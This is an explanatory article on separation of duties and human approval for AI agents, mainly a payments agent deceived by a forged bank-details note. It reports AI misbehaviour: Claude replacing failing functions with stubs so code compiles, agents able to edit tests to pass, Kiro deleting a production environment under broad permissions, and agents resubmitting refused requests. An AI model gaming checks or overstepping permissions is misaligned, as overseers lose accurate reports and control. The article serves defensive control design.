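Relying on an agent's match and re-performing it can look identical on screen. A controller who opens a list of suggested matches and clicks through them is relying on the agent, even if the procedure manual calls this a review. To re-perform a match, she has to take the invoice from the mail system and the order from the purchasing system and decide for herself whether they match. If she works only from documents the agent selected, she may repeat its mistake.

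Sampling saves time but can easily miss a single bad payment. If *k* of *N* payments are wrong and the controller re-performs *n* of them, chosen at random, the chance that she picks at least one wrong payment is

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 40 payments and a sample of 10, she has a 70% chance of picking up a fault that affects four invoices, but only a 25% chance of picking the one payment that went to the thief. A sample suits errors that an agent repeats, such as a misread tax rate. For rare and costly events, it is better to check every case. On Friday only one supplier's bank details changed, so checking all the changes would have taken one phone call. Yang and colleagues give similar advice for code, where they would concentrate on claims that decide what a team accepts or builds on.

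COSO also describes a reconciliation agent that posts a match by itself only when its confidence exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and staff then sample the results. The threshold alone would probably not have stopped the forged note, because the invoice agreed with the supplier file, so the match would have looked certain. A policy exception for any supplier with new bank details would have stopped it, but only if the firm had thought to write one.

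### Tests that existed before the agent started

The same problem arises with software tests, which are small programs that run another program and check the result. A test that someone else wrote before the agent began is comparable to a bank statement, while a test the agent wrote is closer to its own reconciliation sheet. If the agent can edit the older tests, it can change the expected answer to whatever its code produces. Yet Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some people who supervise agents treat test results as guarantees that the code is correct.

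The largest public example is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that the work started from 535,496 lines of Zig and took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of the model running at peak. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

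Nobody could carefully read a million new lines in that time, so Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, so the same files could test both the Zig and the Rust versions. On one Linux system the suite has 60,624 tests, which make about 1.4 million checks. He merged the new code once every test had passed on all six platforms in continuous integration, a service that runs the tests on separate machines after each change. By his account, the team skipped or deleted no tests, and he checked by hand that they were running. Separate copies of Claude also reviewed the changes, and he compared much of the new code with the original himself.

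One episode shows why Sumner needed tests that the agents hadn't written. When he asked for all the parts of the program to compile, or translate into runnable form, Claude replaced functions that had errors with stubs, or empty placeholders. The stubs compiled, much as a plug entry makes a ledger balance, but a test that calls a function and checks its answer will usually fail on a stub. Sumner changed the instructions, and the behaviour stopped within a few hours.

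Another test failed because the program had improved. It expected Bun to reject a file with 25,000 nested tables, but the Rust version, which needed less memory, read the file successfully. Old tests sometimes need changing, so banning all changes to them is unworkable. But if the agent decides when to change them, it can also excuse real failures. A person should approve each change to an existing test. Comparing the number of tests before and after is not enough, because loosening a test doesn't change the total.

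In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), an essay openly hostile to Sumner, Zig's creator Andrew Kelley objects to relying on the test suite at all. He asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of what he calls unreviewed code. Sumner's own figures partly support him. The new version fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig release, and the rewrite introduced 19 known regressions, where something that used to work broke. One regression occurred because a necessary step sat inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the feature worked in the developers' debug builds but failed in the builds that users get.

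But Sumner needed the test suite only to check whether the new program behaves like the old one, which is a narrower question than Kelley's. The suite is strong evidence on that question, but only for behavior the tests cover. The 19 regressions, all since fixed, are few for a program of this size, though they are only the ones somebody has noticed. An accountant would have the same difficulty with a new ledger that agrees with last year's closing balances, because any mistakes in last year's books would carry over.

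### Shared logins, gaps and summaries

A record outside the agent's control can still leave the controller unable to tell what the agent did. A common cause is a shared service account, which mixes the agent's 40 payments with the actions of other programs. KPMG tells firms to ask whether each agent has its own user ID and permissions. Adding a run number to each entry would also let the controller separate this Friday's work from last Friday's.

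Another gap arises when a transaction crosses several systems and each logs only its own part. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, PwC's Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe a scenario in which four agents on four platforms handle sales, revenue entries, purchasing and pay. Every agent stays within its permissions, but in 87 cases the company pays more in commission than it earns on the deal. Nobody notices for nine months, until someone analyses the margins by hand. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend shared identifiers and central logging, so that an auditor can follow one deal through all the systems. This makes the analysis possible, but somebody still has to think of comparing commissions with margins.

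Logs can also have gaps within a single system. If the agent writes and runs a script, the platform may record only that the script ran, not the 12 payments it made. Numbering the entries makes deletions visible, because a jump from 311 to 313 shows that one is missing, and GAO lists such sequence checks among its examples. But numbering can't reveal actions that were never logged. The 12 payments will still appear on the bank statement, which is one reason to compare the log with an outside record even when it looks complete.

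Reviewers are tempted to have a model read long logs. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested this by asking a model and a human coder whether the log supported each of 99 claims from agent reports. The human found no support for 63 of the claims, but the model accepted 37 of those. The model rejected only seven claims that the human found supported. Agreement between the two was only slightly better than chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.185, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The model was a small one from October 2025, so newer models may do better, and the researchers did not choose the claims to be typical of all reports. But most of the model's errors favoured the agent, which is the worse kind of error for a check to make. *VeeReview* (2026), a study of code changes written by agents, had a similar problem with generated explanations, where 21 of 77 statements that a change added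 no test conflicted with the list of changed files.

Better presentation does not necessarily solve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the ordinary log, but they were not meaningfully more accurate overall, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. Twelve people are too few to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

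The agent that paid the thief also followed a reasonable process, and a summary of its log would probably look fine. A simple filter, built without a model, that lists every change to a supplier's bank details would have given the controller only one line to read.

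## Tying an approval to the exact action

If the finance manager tells the agent to ask before it pays anyone, it may well comply, but it can still pay without asking as long as it has the bank login. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026, preprint) found that separation held far better when software outside the model enforced it than when the prompt told the model to respect it. For the factory, that means giving the agent no way to make a payment until someone else has approved it.

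### Who may run which procedure

Businesses built such rules into their software long before AI agents existed. Clark and Wilson turned commercial practice into a model of data integrity in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Most discussions of computer security at the time were about keeping information secret, but a business that handles money worries more about someone corrupting its records, by mistake or for gain.

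In the model, users can't touch protected data directly. They can only run procedures, which are programs that someone has certified to leave the data in a valid state. The system holds a list of permitted combinations and refuses everything else. Each entry has three parts:

(user, procedure, data)

The factory's list might contain (cashier, release payment, bank account) and (bookkeeper, post entry, ledger). For the payments agent, it could add (agent, propose payment, payment queue) but no entry for the bank account. The agent might still misread an invoice or act on a forged note, but the worst result would be a bad proposal. This protection disappears if the agent has a shell on the accounting server and the database password, because it can then edit the ledger without using the listed procedures.

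A person who certifies a procedure is not allowed to run it. If the factory's systems administrator could do both, she could certify a version of the payment program that skips approval for one supplier, then use it to pay that supplier. The system would accept the payment as a permitted run of a certified program. Under the rule, she needs someone else to run the faulty program, and that person may notice the fault or refuse. The same reasoning applies to an agent that writes a script and then runs it, so someone else should certify the script first if it could affect anything important.

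Clark and Wilson's model also requires any procedure that takes in outside data, such as an invoice, to either turn it into valid data or reject it. In the Friday run, the agent copied an account number from a note into the supplier file without any check. A certified procedure for changing bank details could require a record of the controller's phone call to the supplier and reject any change without one.

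Certifying a procedure means showing that it behaves properly for every input it might receive. That is feasible for a short program that changes one field in a supplier file. Nobody can currently do it for a language model, which accepts any text and may give different responses to the same text. It therefore makes more sense to treat the agent as a user who may run a short list of procedures than as a certified procedure.

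### Holding two roles, or using both on one payment

A list of permitted combinations can keep duties apart in two ways. Under static separation, nobody may hold two incompatible roles, so someone who prepares payments never has the right to approve any. Under dynamic separation, a person may hold both roles but can't use both on the same transaction. Two managers can then each prepare payments and approve the other's. For two incompatible duties *a* and *b*, the rules are:

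static: no user holds both *a* and *b*

dynamic: for every transaction *t*, performer(*a*, *t*) ≠ performer(*b*, *t*)

An auditor can check static separation from the list of roles alone, but in a small office payments stop when the only approver is ill. Dynamic separation handles absences better, but the system has to record who prepared each payment, and somebody has to decide what counts as one transaction. If changing a supplier's bank details and paying that supplier are separate transactions, one person can do both without breaking the rule, which makes theft easier. It is safer to count a change of bank details and the next payment to that supplier as one transaction.

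Agents make it easy to appear to satisfy both rules. A firm can create a second login for the same agent in minutes, whereas hiring a second clerk takes weeks. It could then call one login "preparer" and the other "approver" and pass an audit of its role list.

The US standards agency, NIST, sets out a separation-of-duties control for federal agencies, AC-5, in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53). As reproduced in Open Security Architecture's *AC-05 Separation of Duties*, the control requires an organisation to identify and document the duties of individuals that need separating, and then to define access rights in its systems to support the separation. The organisation chooses which duties to separate, so a firm that lists only a few can meet the wording of AC-5 and still let a cashier reconcile the bank account.

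The accompanying guidance adds that security staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit functions. Otherwise one person could give an agent the right to release payments and then remove the evidence. Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* advises organisations to look at all their systems together, because a violation can span several of them. For example, a payments agent may work in the mail system, the accounting system and the bank's website.

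A neighbouring control, AC-3(2), corresponds to the four-eyes principle. According to G5 Cybersecurity's *NIST SP 800-53*, it requires two authorised individuals to approve certain actions before the system carries them out, and it suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder. Both controls refer to individuals, so a firm that uses agents has to decide which individual's duty an agent is performing.

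### One payment, one approval

Suppose the factory takes the bank login away from the agent and sets up two ordinary programs, an approval service and a payment service. The production manager, who knows whether the pumps arrived, approves. The pump supplier's payment then goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes a proposal with the payee, the account number, the amount and the invoice number, and puts it in a queue.
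2. The approval service shows those fields to the production manager. It also looks up the supplier's history and shows that the account number changed today.
3. If he approves, the service stores a fingerprint *h* of the fields, an approval number and an expiry time *T*, in a table that the agent's login can't write to.
4. The payment service, which has the only bank login, calculates the fingerprint again from the instruction it is about to send. It pays only if

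*H*(payee, account, amount, invoice) = *h*, the approval is unused, and the time is before *T*

5. It marks the approval as used and sends the instruction to the bank, with the approval number as the reference.

Some finance departments seem to be moving in this direction. PYMNTS, a trade outlet that covers payments, reports that chief financial officers are taking approval out of the agent and binding it to the exact amount, recipient and account. It describes an emerging rule that nobody should be able to request, approve and execute a movement of money. Trade reporting like this is weak evidence of how common the practice is or how well it works. But each part of it addresses a specific failure:

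| Missing property | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The approver sees the actual fields | The screen shows the agent's summary, "routine payment to pump supplier", and the manager never sees the new account number |
| The approval covers exactly those fields | The manager approves $18,400 to the old account, the agent then reads the forged note and changes the number, and the approval still counts |
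| The approval works once | The bank's reply gets lost, the agent submits the payment again, and $36,800 leaves the account |
| The approval expires | The factory sends the pumps back on Monday, and three weeks later a restarted run finds the unused approval and pays |
| A separate component executes | The agent has the bank login and can pay with no approval at all |

The last failure makes the other four properties irrelevant, because an agent that can reach the bank directly doesn't need the approval service. An agent that can write to the table of approvals poses a similar problem, because it can create its own approval.

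Exact approvals are a nuisance in daily use. If the agent corrects an amount by 40 cents after the manager has approved it, the fingerprint changes and he has to approve again. A firm may allow small differences, but the limit should then be part of the approval. The manager can also approve 40 payments at once if the service shows him the whole list and stores a single fingerprint that covers every line, not just the total.

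Crashes make it hard to ensure that an approval works exactly once. If the payment service pays first and crashes before marking the approval as used, it will pay again when it restarts. If it marks the approval first and then crashes, the supplier may get nothing. Marking first is better for payments because suppliers are more likely to report a missing payment than an extra one. After a crash, the service can check whether the bank received an instruction with that approval number, and send a new one only if it did not.

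These checks ensure only that the factory pays what the manager approved. If the screen showed the thief's account number when the manager approved the payment, the fingerprint will still match and the thief will get the money. The notice that the account changed today gives the manager a reason to stop, if he reads it.

### Approving the exact bytes in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that a team at Amazon built on the same idea. L3M is a harness, the software that turns a model's requests into actions. One of its design rules is that no party that can write an action may also authorise it.

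In L3M, for example, an agent may edit a Makefile, a text file that lists the commands for building a program, but only a person can "bless" it. The blessing is a fingerprint of the file, the files it includes and the scripts it calls, and L3M stores it where no agent session can write. Any later edit to these files withdraws the approval. The agent also can't add its own instructions when it runs a blessed file, since that would be an easy way around the fingerprint.

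Unlike an approval from the factory's approval service, the blessing has no expiry date, and the agent can run an unchanged file as often as it likes. That is reasonable for building software, where a repeat usually uses little more than computing time, but poorly suited to paying suppliers. L3M doesn't guarantee that an outside action happens exactly once, either. It logs each action before starting it, but if it crashes before storing the result, the same uncertainty remains as with an unanswered payment instruction.

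L3M can also split the work between two agents. A builder agent writes and compiles the code but is not allowed to run the result. A runner agent receives the finished program, identified by its fingerprint, and can run it but not change it. If someone plants an instruction in a document the builder reads, it may produce a harmful program, but that program will not run until it has been handed over. Eisenach and colleagues note that compiling can itself execute code, so the builder needs a confined environment of its own.

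An agent can get around an approval rule if it can create a helper agent that has the right to approve. In L3M, a person writes the first set of permissions, and an agent can't add to its own or give a helper any that it doesn't hold. If an agent asks for a helper with wider permissions, L3M rejects the request instead of reducing it to what is allowed.

Eisenach and colleagues wrote L3M in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs, and proved that many of these individual checks do what they claim. They do not claim to have proved that a whole session is safe. The proofs also depend on what the person at the top decided. If she gives one agent access to both private source code and the entire internet, L3M will allow it, and she can still approve a bad action.

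By default, L3M reviews only actions that it can't undo and whose reach nobody has limited beforehand. Editing a file needs no review, because L3M keeps the old version. Fetching a web page can't be undone, but it needs no review either if a person has listed the sites the agent may contact.

A factory could treat payments similarly. Draft entries are easy to reverse and need no approval. A bank transfer is hard to reverse, but the production manager could approve in advance any payment under $1,000 to an account that hasn't changed for a year. That rule would have left the pump payment for him to decide and would probably have cleared most small invoices. It would also allow some errors under the limit, such as paying a listed supplier twice.

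When an action needs review in L3M, another AI model looks at it first, and a person decides only if the agent and the reviewer still disagree. Eisenach and colleagues measured the overhead on 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with Claude Opus 5 as the agent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reviewer. Reviewing every shell command required roughly 85% more model calls and 50% more tokens, the units of text that models process. Only 2.4% of the reviewed commands would have reached a person. The share of tasks the agent solved within three attempts changed little, from 41.7% without review to 40.5% or 43.2% with it, depending on whether L3M automatically accepted or rejected the disputed commands.

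Without the shell, the agent had only tools that needed no review and solved even fewer tasks (27.0%). Claude Code, a commercial coding agent that ran with all permission checks off, solved 59.5%, although Eisenach and colleagues attribute much of that gap to L3M's lack of tuning. These experiments measured how much the restrictions reduced the number of tasks solved, but did not test how many harmful actions the reviewer would stop.

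### Kiro and the engineer's permissions, December 2025

A second person's approval also fails if the agent can act with the first person's full rights. This was the issue in a mid-December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times report, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild an environment, which interrupted a system that customers used for 13 hours.

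According to the same report, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them, with the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person to approve the changes, although AWS would normally have required this.

Amazon disputes that AI was to blame. In its public statement, the company attributes the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and says the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as very limited, affecting only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 geographic regions. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

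The Financial Times also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool, but Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS entirely false. Fortune (2026) adds that internal Amazon documents had listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. Outsiders can't settle these disputes from anonymous sources and company statements.

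The accounts agree, however, that the permissions were too broad. An agent working under an engineer's login can delete whatever the engineer can, and the system can't distinguish the agent's commands from the engineer's. Kiro's default authorisation request helps prevent surprises, but it goes to the engineer using the agent, who can then approve a change made in his own name.

Afterwards, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use. The new rule doesn't show which explanation of the incident is right. The Decoder finds it hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error, but a company that blamed its access controls would also want to tighten them. The rule puts a second person between an engineer's agent and the live system. However, reviewing a request for access is a weaker check than reviewing the proposal to delete an environment,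 because the access may last for hours and allow many different actions.

### A conflict check for chains of agents

When several agents handle one transaction, a list of their names can hide the fact that one person controls them all. The following check is an illustration of how a system could detect this, and not an established standard. For each transaction, it takes three steps:

1. List who performed each duty.
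2. Replace every agent with its delegator, the person on whose instruction and authority it acts, and with the credentials it used, such as its login.
3. Refuse the transaction if two incompatible duties have a name in common.

After the replacement, the system lets the transaction through only if no name appears under two incompatible duties.

Suppose Dana, an accounts clerk at the factory, runs two agents. One prepares payments under the login "ap-prepare", and the other approves them under the login "ap-approve". A check that compares logins finds two different ones and accepts the payment. After the replacement, Dana's name appears under both duties:

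| Case | Preparing | Approving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana runs both agents | Dana, ap-prepare | Dana, ap-approve | Refuse: both contain Dana |
| Dana and Omar run one agent each, through a shared login | Dana, finance-bots | Omar, finance-bots | Refuse: both contain finance-bots |
| Dana's agent prepares and Omar approves in person | Dana, ap-prepare | Omar | Accept |

The check rejects the payment in the second case because either agent could have used the shared login to do the other's job. The same method lists an engineer under both duties if he authorises a change that his own agent carries out.

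When an agent creates helper agents, the system must keep replacing each agent with its owner until it reaches a person. This is simple in L3M because a helper's name begins with its parent's name. For example, alice/main/worker belongs to alice/main, which belongs to Alice. The tracing should stop at the person who gave the instruction. If it continued up the organisation chart, every requester and approver would trace back to the chief executive, and the system would refuse every transaction.

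The names have to come from the platform and the login system, because an agent that fills in its own delegator can get it wrong or copy a name from a forged document. The factory also has to protect the software that passes work from one agent to the next. Acciarri and Sullivan recommend controlling changes to this software as strictly as changes to any financially significant system. Someone who can edit it could choose who approves Dana's payments, a conflict similar to that of an administrator who can both certify a procedure and run it.

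Acciarri and Sullivan also advise firms to assess segregation of duties across the whole chain of a transaction, since every agent in their scenario passed its own platform's access review. The conflict check covers the whole chain if all the systems use the same transaction number. It might still have missed the excessive commissions in that scenario, because no name would appear twice if four different teams ran the four agents under separate logins.

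A dishonest manager with obedient staff would also pass the check. At Barings, it would have listed the clerks who typed the false entries under their own names, but not shown that they reported to Leeson.

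## People as second approvers

A system can record that two people approved a payment, but the second approval may have changed nothing. Its value depends on what the second person looks at, what she gains by agreeing and whether she can refuse in practice. When researchers tested second approvers and checkers in bribery games, on hospital wards and with aircrews, the second person often added much less than the four-eyes principle assumes.

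### Two officials and one bribe

Requiring two officials to agree ought to make bribery harder. If each would accept a quarter of the bribes and they decide independently, both will accept only one bribe in sixteen. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this with 192 participants in Munich. A briber could send an official up to 12 units of play money, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted could keep the money and do nothing, or do the briber a favour in return. The favour cost the official 4 units, earned the briber 16 and took 24 from participants outside the exchange or from a donation to Doctors without Borders.

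Some bribers faced one official and others faced two, and everyone kept the same partners for ten rounds. Where there were two officials, they first chose separately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again, and if they still disagreed, they could exchange messages for a minute. If that didn't settle it, the honest choice counted, so either official could veto the deal.

Single officials completed a corrupt deal in 25% of the possible cases. Pairs did so in 42% when they split the bribe and in 47% when each official received the full amount. Most of the officials who could have used the veto gave it up. Pairs that received the full amount initially disagreed about the favour in 32% of cases, and 73% of those cases still ended in a corrupt deal. Of the 132 statements officials exchanged, 56% were about how to earn more from the briber, and only 12% mentioned the harm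 to others.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side and got a more favourable result. The four-eyes requirement had no effect in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. One possible reason for the difference is that their two bribers had to agree without talking. This detail comes from Horten (2018), *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, a student seminar paper that tested whether talking matters.

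Horten had 177 people play a game in which a firm's bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it. When the officials had no contact, each accepted 50% of the bribes and both accepted 25%, exactly as expected if they decided independently. When they could chat for 30 seconds first, each accepted 52%, but both accepted 41%. The chat hardly made anyone more willing to take a bribe, but it made the officials agree more often, including on refusals, so fewer deals were blocked by just one official. The players earned only snacks and drinks, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests collecting both decisions before the approvers talk.

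An AI agent takes no share of a bribe, so these games don't measure how well a person checks its proposals. They are more informative about the people around the agent. If the factory pays its finance and production managers bonuses for settling invoices quickly, both gain when the agent's payments go through. The games may also exaggerate the danger. An honest official in them couldn't report her partner, but tips from employees exposed many of the frauds in ACFE's survey.

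### Lying in pairs

A checker usually sees the maker's answer before giving her own. Weisel and Shalvi (2015), in *The collaborative roots of corruption*, studied a dice game that followed the same order. Player A rolled a die in private and reported the number. Player B saw the report, then did the same with another die. Under one payment rule, each player earned the reported number in euros if the two reports matched, and neither earned anything otherwise. Twenty pairs played 20 rounds under each rule, and another 36 people played both parts alone.

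| Who played | How the second player earned money | Reported matches |
|---|---|---|
| Honest players (calculated) | Any rule | 17% |
| Pairs | A fixed €1 per round, match or no match | 42% |
| One person in both parts | The matching number in euros | 55% |
| Pairs | The matching number in euros, like the first player | 82% |

Fixed pay halved the number of matches, but pairs still reported more than twice as many as honest reporting would produce. Some second players lied purely for their partner's benefit. Second players also seem to have been influenced by what the first player reported. In five of the pairs with equal pay, player A reported a six every time, and all five partners reported a match every time. Only five of the other 15 partners reported a match every time.

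An approver's pay should therefore not depend on how much she approves, but separate pay does not guarantee honesty. In another dice experiment, one member of each pair only monitored the other and was paid independently, yet the pairs lied at least as much as individuals.

*Collaborative Dishonesty* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021) combined the results of 123 experimental treatments with 10,923 participants. People lied more when the stakes were high and less when lying hurt a third party. In games with several rounds, they also lied more when their partners lied, and lying increased as the game went on. This suggests that two approvers who work together for months could drift towards approving everything, though the games lasted minutes.

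The meta-analysis covers only games in which a group could profit from lying and faced no punishment for it. In one game, the second player checked whether the first had told the truth, but she earned money only if she approved the report and the first player had chosen to pay her. Few firms would pay a controller that way. A salaried controller who risks her job by approving a false payment probably behaves better than the average player. Her more common failure is missing an honest mistake.

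### The second nurse

Hospitals have long asked a second nurse to check a medicine before a patient receives it. At a children's hospital in Sydney, researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer compared each dose with the patient's records without knowing whether anyone had double-checked it. The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or the hospital's policy as an error, so many errors may not have endangered a child.

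The hospital required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses and left it to the nurses for the rest:

| Hospital's rule | Errors per 100 doses with a double-check | Errors per 100 doses without one |
|---|---|---|
| Double-check required | 72 | 71 |
| Double-check optional | 29 | 37 |

The required checks made no measurable difference. Hospital policy required independent checks, in which neither nurse tells the other what to expect, but nurses checked only 36 of the 3,563 doses this way. For 92.5% of doses, the first nurse told the second at least one of the details the second was supposed to verify, such as the drug's name or the dose. This is called a primed check, and it encourages the second nurse to confirm the first one's answer. An audit that recorded only whether a second nurse had checked each dose would have found that staff followed the policy more than 93% of the time.

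Thirty-six independent checks are too few to measure their effect, so the data don't show that independent checks work and primed ones don't. Nearly all the optional checks were primed too, yet the nurses who made them had fewer errors. A plausible explanation is that nurses asked for help when they were unsure, and less experienced nurses did ask more often. But the researchers only observed what nurses chose to do, so other differences between the doses could explain part of the gap.

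A person who asks for help because she is unsure tells the checker where to look. An agent can do this too, and a firm should encourage it. But it would not have helped with the forged note, because nothing in the run suggested that the agent doubted the new account.

Many approval screens for agents prime the approver by showing the agent's conclusion first. A production manager who reads "Supplier has changed banks, details updated, pay $18,400?" has an answer and an explanation before he sees any evidence. He may then open the invoice, find the note about the new bank and take it as confirmation. To check independently, he would look up the supplier's account number in last year's contract before seeing the number the agent proposes.

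Even a conscientious second check misses many errors. In a simulation with 43 pairs of intensive-care and emergency nurses, researchers planted errors. Seven of the 21 pairs assigned to double-check noticed them, compared with two of the 22 pairs assigned to single-check.

### Crews and cockpit automation

The nurses were checking another person's work. Aviation researchers have studied how well people check a machine's work, and whether a second person helps. Automation bias is their term for the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid although other information contradicts it. The production manager would make an omission error if the agent failed to mention the new account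 number and he never looked for a change. He would make a commission error if he approved the payment because the agent told him the account was correct, even though last year's contract was open in front of him and showed a different number.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those with only the instruments responded far better than those with the aid. An aid can therefore make people miss problems they would have noticed on their own.

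Skitka et al. (2000), in *Automation bias and errors*, tested whether two people would resist automation bias better than one. They found that crews and people working alone were equally likely to miss events that the automation had failed to indicate (omission errors) and equally likely to follow a wrong directive (commission errors). Training about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This makes sense because a person can learn to distrust an instruction on the screen, but when the automation fails to give a warning, there is nothing on the screen to distrust.

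Telling people that they will be held responsible may not help either. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots trained on computerised cockpits fly scenarios with automation failures.

The researchers tried to make some pilots more accountable, but this had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable in the first place.

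Pilots in that study also tended to remember seeing signals that had not been there. A firm that wants to know whether its approver looked at the contract should therefore log which documents she opened, rather than ask her later.

The cockpit experiments resemble approving an agent's proposal more closely than the bribery games do, and they are evidence against adding a second approver who reads the same screen as the first. But cockpit aids of that period gave alerts and instructions, whereas a language model can give reasons and answer questions. That could make a wrong proposal more convincing or easier to expose, and we can't tell which from the cockpit studies.

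### Approval rates and rising volume

Anthropic has reported that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission requests. Most requests from a coding agent are probably harmless, such as a request to run a test, and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The high approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people click through without reading, although it is sometimes taken as proof.

Suppose an agent makes 400 requests, 8 of them harmful, and the reviewer approves 372 (93%) and refuses 28. The 28 could include all 8 harmful requests or none of them, and the approval rate would be the same. To judge the reviewer, a firm needs to find out independently which requests were harmful and count how many of those she refused.

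The amount of work to review is also growing. He et al. (July 2026) found that authored pull requests (proposed code changes) rose to 2.09 times their baseline at one firm. If total review time had stayed the same, reviewers would have spent less than half as much time on each change, on average. The figure counts only pull requests, so it does not show whether the reviews got worse.

A clearer display of the agent's reasoning may not make reviews more reliable. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested made people faster but not meaningfully more accurate. This fits the research on primed checks, because a reviewer who reads a well-organised account of the agent's reasoning still starts from the agent's answer.

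Agents also make it cheap to ask again. A clerk whose payment the manager refuses will usually think twice before submitting it again, but an agent may revise the wording and resubmit it within seconds. If a reviewer wrongly approves a harmful request with probability *q* each time she sees it, and her decisions are independent, the chance that she approves it at least once in *r* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*r*

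If *q* is 10%, five attempts raise the chance of approval from 10% to 41%. A refusal should therefore block the invoice until a person reopens it, and the next reviewer should see the earlier refusal and the reason.

### 400 requests a day

If an agent makes 400 requests a day and each takes three minutes to check, the work takes 20 hours. A person who can review for six hours a day gets through 120. The other 280 wait until the next day, when another 400 arrive, and by the end of a five-day week the backlog is 1,400. The firm can hire four reviewers, slow the agent down, or change how one reviewer works. With one reviewer, it has three main options:

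| Option | How she spends six hours | What the firm gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Skim | 54 seconds on each of the 400 requests | Any check that needs a document or a phone call |
| Sample | Three minutes on each of 120 requests chosen at random | Approval before the action for the other 280 |
| Approve by class | A standing rule covers 300 requests, and she spends three minutes on each of the other 100 | A separate look at each request that fits the rule |

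Skimming leaves the best-looking record, because every request has an approval with a name and a time. In 54 seconds the approver can compare two numbers on the screen, but she can't find last year's contract and call the supplier. In the Sydney hospital, a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average. Skimming also makes it hard to hold her responsible, because the log doesn't show which requests she considered and which she approved without thinking.

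Sampling lets her do a proper check, but, as with the sample of invoices, it is better at catching repeated errors than a single bad request, which has a 70% chance of going unchecked. If the other 280 go ahead without her, the firm no longer applies the four-eyes principle to them. That may be acceptable for draft entries, which someone can correct later, but not for large transfers.

A reviewer who approves by class decides on a rule instead of on each request. For example, the factory approves payments under $1,000 to unchanged accounts in advance. The reviewer then needs five hours for the remaining 100 requests and can use the sixth to check a sample of 20 payments approved under the rule. However, any faulty request that fits the rule passes automatically. A dishonest supplier could split a false bill for $18,400 into 19 invoices of about $968 each. A weekly limit for each supplier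 would stop this, but only if whoever writes the rule thinks to include it.

For most firms, approval by class with a sample is probably the best of the three. It uses the reviewer's time on requests where a refusal can prevent a loss, such as large payments, new suppliers and changed bank details. The firm can also see from the written rule which payments nobody examines, whereas skimming hides this. Something other than the agent should assign each request to a class. An ordinary program can do this from the amount and the supplier's history.

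### Checking the pump payment before seeing the proposal

Suppose the agent proposes to pay the pump supplier $18,400, and the rule sends the request to the production manager. The approval service first shows him the purchase order, the delivery note and last year's contract, which it takes from systems that the agent can't edit. He then has to enter the amount the factory owes and the last four digits of the supplier's account before the service shows him the agent's proposal and explanation.

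With the forged note, the digits the manager enters from the contract differ from those in the proposal, so the service holds the payment until the controller has phoned the supplier. The manager doesn't have to be suspicious or notice the change, because an ordinary program compares the digits. The method fails if he copies them from the invoice, so the service shouldn't show him the invoice's bank details until he has answered.

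The evidence for showing the documents first is indirect. The students who flew with instruments alone noticed more than those with an automated aid, and the nurses' primed checks had no measurable benefit when the hospital required them. Neither study involved an agent or compared screens that showed the same material in different orders. A firm could run that comparison by using each order for half of its requests.

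The evidence for having the approver commit to a view before he hears another is somewhat more direct. In Horten's game, officials decided independently when they could not talk, and in Schickora's, many who had first chosen honestly changed their minds. Both results concern bribery, where the other official offered a shared profit, so an agent's explanation may have a smaller effect. But the safeguard takes little effort, since the manager only has to enter two numbers.

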